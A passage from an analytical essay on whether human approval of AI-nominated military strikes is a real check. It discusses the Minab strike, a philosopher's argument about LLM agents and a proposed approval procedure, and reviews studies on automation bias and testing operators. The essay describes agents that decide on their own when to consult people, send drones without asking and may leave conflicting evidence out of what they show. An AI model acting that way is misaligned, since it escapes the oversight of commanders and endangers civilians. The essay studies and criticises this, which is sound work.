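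Even less is known about Claude's role in the strike. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Centcom, which declined to comment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). If Anthropic does not know, a lawyer for the victims' families is unlikely to find out without the investigation report.

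Minab is relevant to human confirmation even though no role for AI has been proven. People approved a strike based on a false description of a building, the same mistake an officer makes when he approves a wrong nomination from software. Faster preparation adds to the danger because more old errors reach the point of approval in less time. Hundreds of new sites were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and analysts may have had more than they could check.

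### When AI agents gather and interpret the evidence

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude, will weaken human approval further. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and continues until it determines that it has reached the goal.

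Her example is a commander who believes a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. An older system could look only for things somebody had specified beforehand. The agent can search all the available footage, find that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and name the most likely truck. If it isn't confident enough, it can send a drone for another look without asking anybody.

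Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful and also take decisions away from people. Agents take the initiative, including in deciding when to consult a person. They interpret ambiguous evidence and the commander's instructions. They break a goal into smaller ones and reorder them as conditions change. They also remember earlier events, so an agent that once detected a vehicle's colour changing in shade may accept a weaker match the next time. An observer may then be unable to tell whether the agent used information the observer lacked or made a mistake.

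Her conclusion rests on the view that any standard of human judgement must at least require a person's judgement to be a main part of the explanation and the justification for what happened. How evidence was gathered and interpreted usually explains why a force hit one target and not another. If an agent did that work, she argues, the judgement of the person who approved the strike explains little of what happened, so using such agents for these tasks in lethal operations fails the test of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" that diplomats in Geneva have discussed.

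She answers the objection that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent by arguing that, once the agent has reinterpreted its goals many times in changing conditions, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's explain a particular result. She also argues that people could not supervise the agent unaided, because it does too much too quickly for anyone to follow without another AI system, which would also have to interpret events.

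A harder objection is that commanders have always approved strikes using evidence that others gathered. An admiral, for example, does not read the intercepts himself. By Davidovic's test, his judgement may explain little about why his staff chose one building over another, yet few people would say that his approval counts for nothing. The difference from machine-proposed targets is that he can ask the analyst what she ruled out and hold her responsible, and several analysts with different backgrounds may also disagree in front of him.

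In the truck example, suppose the agent searches 400 clips and shows the commander the three with the patch of blue. He can check those three in under two minutes. To find out whether another clip shows a child in blue climbing out of the same truck, he would have to look through the other 397, which at 30 seconds each would take more than three hours. Davidovic's argument is strongest about what an agent leaves out, because the commander can question evidence he sees much more easily than evidence he doesn't know exists.

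An agent could still be easier to audit than a human staff if it records every source it opened and every one it rejected. At Minab, the warning was in a system that the people preparing the target list did not see, and an agent with access to both systems might have found it. That would help the person approving the target only if the agent showed him the conflicting warning instead of deciding that the older classification was more reliable.

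How far armed forces already rely on such agents is unclear. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the arms company Anduril, fits Davidovic's description of the task, but she says there is no public evidence that it has a language model at its core. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, however, calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In June, NDTV reported, Stanley said that the department was building a network of AI agents that would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. He did not explain how much of the evidence a person would see before making such a decision.

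## How to make confirmation a real check

A rule that people must approve strikes where civilians may be present has no effect until somebody decides that it covers a particular place. Such a rule would obviously have covered the places struck in Gaza and Iran, and people did approve those strikes, so armed forces also have to make approval a real check. Both problems have partial solutions, most of which armed forces could test before a war.

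### Deciding where the rule applies

The simplest way to decide when a weapon needs approval is for a commander to mark the areas where civilians may be before a mission. The weapon may not fire inside those zones without approval. Software can enforce the boundaries without recognising what is inside them, but they reflect what the commander believed when he drew them. An American database listed the school in Minab as part of a military site, so a commander relying on that database would probably have left the school outside the zone. Commanders also have a reason to draw zones small, since attacks inside them take longer.

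A force could instead require approval whenever the drone's sensors detect someone who may be a civilian. Sensors can follow people as they move, which a map cannot, but they work much better for crowds than for individuals. If the software has a 70 per cent chance of detecting each person in view, independently of the others, it will detect at least one member of a group of three 97 per cent of the time, but it will miss a lone shepherd 30 per cent of the time. It may not detect a family indoors at all. It also shares the targeting software's errors, so if the drone mistakes a plumber for a fighter, it won't request approval before attacking him.

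The other option is to require confirmation everywhere and list exceptions, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose for whole types of weapon. This default would prevent a drone from firing on its own in places nobody has thought about, which zones would allow. Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the default extends that idea to places.

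A sensible rule would combine these triggers. Confirmation is the default, and a commander may lift it in writing for a named area, type of target and number of hours if he has evidence that civilians are absent. The exception lapses when the evidence goes out of date, which took 20 minutes on the empty steppe described earlier if nobody blocked the road. The drone's sensors can restore the requirement but never lift it, so a false alarm adds one approval. If the sensors restore it while the drone has no link to its operator, the drone has to break off the attack.

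Exceptions to human approval must depend on the target as well as the place. An exception could cover the air defences of a city under drone attack, under the conditions described earlier, but not a drone hunting people in the market town.

### A procedure for the drone over the market

Suppose that at eleven o'clock a drone's software flags a man beside a bread stall as a fighter carrying a launcher. The steps below would give the operator a fair chance of catching a mistake. The time limits are suggestions because no experiment has established the right ones for drone strikes.

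1. **Fresh imagery, without the label.** The operator sees live video of the man, a few seconds old at most, and records whether he looks like a fighter, a civilian or neither clearly. Only then does the screen show the software's reasons and confidence. This prevents strikes based on old information, like those on houses in Gaza that the target had already left, and makes the operator form a view of his own. A frame around the man would still give the software's answer away, so the system should sometimes frame people it has not flagged.
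2. **Evidence the classifier did not use.** The operator needs at least one fact from elsewhere, such as a second camera angle, footage from an hour earlier or a report from a patrol. This addresses errors that the person and the machine share. At Minab, several reviewers seem to have relied on the same wrong record.
3. **A civilian estimate.** The operator counts the people within the weapon's danger area, adds those who may be indoors, and enters the number. If it exceeds the commander's limit, the strike goes to a senior officer and a lawyer. Without this step an operator may watch only the target and miss someone like the child visible in the Kabul video.
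4. **A minimum time.** The approval button stays locked for two minutes, which rules out approvals of 20 seconds.
5. **Freedom to refuse.** The operator can refuse with one click, and nobody counts refusals against him or ranks units by the number of strikes. Approving takes a written reason. This removes some of the personal incentive to agree with the machine.
6. **No attack without a link.** The approval lapses if the link fails before the weapon leaves the drone, which then flies to an agreed place. While the missile is in the air, the operator keeps watching and can steer it to an empty spot. These measures keep a jammed drone from acting on its own and protect people who walk into the danger area after the approval.
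7. **A record.** The system saves the video as the operator saw it, his first answer, the other evidence, the civilian estimate, the time taken and his name. Later reviewers can then compare what the rules required with what people did, which nobody outside the Israeli army can do for the strikes in Gaza.

Parts of this list come from civilian practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people make their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, record their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and face no career penalty for overriding the machine. It also advises designers to show a range instead of a single figure, so the operator should see "between 40 and 80 per cent likely" if the software cannot be more precise.

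If a force could take only one of these steps, it should probably provide independent evidence, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

When a man on a rooftop is aiming a rocket at a passing patrol, the procedure is shorter. The operator still checks the live picture for bystanders, but the two-minute lock and the second-source requirement don't apply.

### Cognitive forcing and "mindful" control

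Cognitive forcing uses design features that interrupt a decision so that the user has to think before going on. Examples include delaying an answer and asking for the operator's own view first. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists for the same purpose.

In April 2026, Holland Michel proposed that this kind of design serve a new standard, "mindful" rather than "meaningful" human control. Under this standard, users are present, conscious and undistracted, and notice when they are too tired, biased or short of information to decide well. He objects that the older term allows a person to have an off switch and a place in the chain of command without ever paying attention. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly treats "meaningful human deliberation" as a precondition for meaningful human control.

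The proposal identifies a problem that most definitions of meaningful human control leave vague, but a state of mind could hardly be verified under a treaty. The proposal would be more useful after an attack, when investigators could ask, as Holland Michel suggests, whether the user was attentive or trusted the AI uncritically. They could answer only with records like those in the seventh step. Holland Michel's example of cognitive forcing is more practical. The interface would require the user to check through other sources that no civilians are near a target before approving the attack. That check could help even a distracted user by giving him information he did not have.

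The evidence that forcing reduces deference is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of the meals. In the plain versions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw the suggestion.

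| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% |

Forcing therefore undid a little less than half of the damage done by bad advice. Overall accuracy at picking the ingredient barely changed, at 57 per cent with forcing and 56 without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, people must have done worse with forcing when it was right. I estimate from those averages that they scored about 67 per cent on these questions with forcing and 72 without. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes this drawback. The trade-off is more worthwhile for a drone over a market than in a test of nutrition, because killing a civilian by accepting bad advice is worse than letting a fighter go by rejecting good advice.

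Other experiments suggest that what the user has to do matters more than the interruption. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed reduced it less, and combining the two may have been ineffective or even harmful. Yet users thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Buçinca and her co-authors likewise found that people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An armed force that chose an interface based on operators' preferences could easily choose one that does less to reduce overreliance.

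A user can also satisfy a forcing function without thinking. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and medical students ten cases designed to mislead them, and had half of them complete a checklist after each one. The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average and the others got 3.1, a difference well within chance. The checklist group didn't take significantly longer, so the researchers wondered whether people had simply clicked through. Only 76 participants gave usable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

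In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. A simple warning at the moment of manipulation cut the share of steered choices that people accepted from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. When the warning also required a written reply, the researchers found no detectable benefit over no warning, though with 30 people in each group they could have missed a small one. This is a reason to keep the written justification for a strike short and to check whether it helps.

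Warnings seem to work better when they contain information about the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial does not show which of the two cues helped, but the result fits the idea that operators need a second source more than they need to be told to think harder.

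Training alone does not stop people from following bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an earlier trial with 44 AI-trained physicians, in which wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. Even the West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested followed some bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, reports mixed results overall. It lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped, and showing the AI's uncertainty among those that did not. Since none of these tasks involved a weapon, a force should test its own interface on its own operators.

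### Testing operators with false nominations

Airports already test how well baggage screeners spot rare dangers by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real baggage and recording whether the screener notices. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who misses too many has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). An armed force could test weapon operators the same way in exercises by inserting false target nominations, such as clips of men whom the testers know to be civilians. The test would measure the miss rate, which is the share of false nominations that the operator approves.

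Suppose an operator rejects all 60 false nominations in a test. If his true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent. Testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that his miss rate is below about 5 per cent. If he had rejected ten out of ten, they could be equally confident only that it was below about 26 per cent. If he had approved one of the 60, the limit would be nearly 8 per cent.

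The careful reviewer in the earlier town example approved 20 per cent of false nominations, or 98 civilians. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, he would approve about 25, and seven in eight of his approvals would be correct. The test must also include real fighters, because otherwise an operator who refuses every nomination would get a perfect score.

Refusal rates are much easier to collect than miss rates, but can't replace them. In the town, the careful reviewer refused 401 of 670 nominations, or 60 per cent. A reviewer who refused 60 per cent at random would approve 196 civilians instead of the careful reviewer's 98, and 72 fighters instead of 171. At the front, where nearly all nominations are correct, the careful reviewer would be just as careful but refuse only 6 per cent.

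A falling refusal rate could mean that the software has improved or that the operator has stopped looking, and the first can cause the second. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people found a smaller share of targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when targets appeared in 2 per cent of images instead of 50 per cent. When the software is accurate, wrong nominations are the rare targets that the operator has to find.

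Planted tests may improve operators' detection of mistakes as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding trials with known targets throughout the session raised detection of the rare targets in the ordinary trials from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. In another, the benefit did not extend to a target that never appeared in the planted trials. If testers plant only men with pipes, operators may get better at spotting pipes but not at noticing a wounded soldier or a child, so the tests need to cover many kinds of mistake.

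Operators may recognise the tests. In the airport study, 51 screeners rated 600 test images, and 34 per cent of the images seemed to show something artificial or an unrealistic situation. The figure was 65 per cent for images of loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. If an operator spots a third of the false nominations as tests and refuses them all, but approves 10 per cent of the rest, his measured miss rate will be under 7 per cent when his true rate is 10 per cent. Recorded footage from the force's own drones would be harder to recognise as a test than staged scenes, but testers could use it only if they could establish who the people in it were.

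Airports can plant tests during normal work because a wrong answer leads only to a bag search. Mixing false nominations into live attacks is far more dangerous because a software fault could direct a missile at one. Exercises on separate equipment are safer, although operators who know they are in an exercise may look harder than usual. A force could reduce that problem by replaying whole recorded shifts, including the long dull stretches, instead of presenting 60 clips in a row.

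### How many decisions an operator can make

If each decision takes five minutes, an operator can make at most 12 an hour. The practical limit is lower because nominations don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random at an average of ten an hour, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 12.5 minutes before the operator starts on one. At eight an hour, the wait is five minutes. People may move during the wait, so a cap of about eight an hour, with breaks, is more realistic.

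The rule also has to cover the nominations above the cap. Suppose 20 an hour reach one operator who handles 12. After four hours, 32 are waiting, and the last of them will wait two hours and 40 minutes. Nominations should therefore expire after a few minutes. Otherwise the operator will either hurry or approve strikes on information that is hours old.

For the whole town, 670 nominations at five minutes each come to about 56 hours of work. If the drones produce them over a six-hour morning, the force needs ten operators working without a pause, or 14 at eight decisions an hour. It could cut that number by making the software nominate only its highest-confidence matches, though operators would then never see some of the fighters. If decisions per hour are capped, a commander who wants more strikes has to find more operators and can't ask the existing ones to work faster.

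### Lost targets and ways around the rules

The main military drawback of the procedure is that fighters leave while the operator is checking. The careful reviewer approved 171 of the 180 fighters whom the software had flagged. If a third of those 171 walked out of view during the five minutes, the force could attack only 114. The delay would also spare about a third of the civilians he had wrongly approved. A fighter who has gone home may be easier to attack lawfully later, on a road out of town, but some of these men will attack somebody first. For a force under pressure, this is a serious objection, more so than the wages of 14 operators.

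People will also find ways to follow the procedure while avoiding the effort and delay it is meant to impose. An operator can look elsewhere while the two minutes run out, or paste the same reason into every approval. If the limit for a strike without a senior officer is five civilians, he may undercount to stay below it. A commander can renew the same exception every morning without fresh evidence, or classify ordinary targets as urgent.

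Several of these tricks show up in the records. A cluster of estimates just below the limit is suspicious, and so is a unit's use of the urgent procedure for 40 per cent of its strikes. Reviewers can compare civilian estimates with video from after the strike and read a random sample of approvals, a practice that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends. They should come from outside the unit, since its commander answers for the results. Their work protects civilians only if somebody acts on it, and secrecy, like the Pentagon's over Minab, makes it harder to check whether anyone has.

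### Limits set by designers and commanders

Some writers think this focus on the operator is misplaced. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators, and argues that operators in some ways have the least control. They get tired, defer to the machine and may have an interface that hides the machine's uncertainty. The limits a commander sets on area, targets and time can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

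The town example supports this view. The figures below use the earlier formula and the same software, which flags 90 per cent of fighters and, unless the table gives a different rate, 5 per cent of civilians.

| Limit set beforehand | Correct strikes, no reviewer | Correct strikes, careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None (2% of people are fighters) | 27% | 64% |
| Better software, which flags 1% of civilians | 65% | 90% |
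| An area where 10% of people are fighters | 67% | 90% |
| An area where half are fighters | 95% | 99% |

Better software or a better choice of area achieves about as much as a careful reviewer, and either works well alongside one. These limits take none of the operator's time and keep working when an enemy jams the link. But the last column probably overstates how well reviewers perform, because they tend to miss more mistakes as mistakes become rarer.

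The limits also have weaknesses. A commander seldom knows what share of the people in a district are fighters, and fighters who learn where the drones may attack can move to a neighboring area. Even in the best area in the table, one strike in 20 hits a civilian if nobody checks. Limits set in advance can't account for later changes, such as a man dropping his rifle.

Operators can confirm a strike only if the weapon's design allows it. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission set up by the Dutch government, recommends building in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage of development. If a government buys drones without an antenna, like the ones found in Zaporizhzhia, its commanders can't add human confirmation later by changing the rules of engagement.
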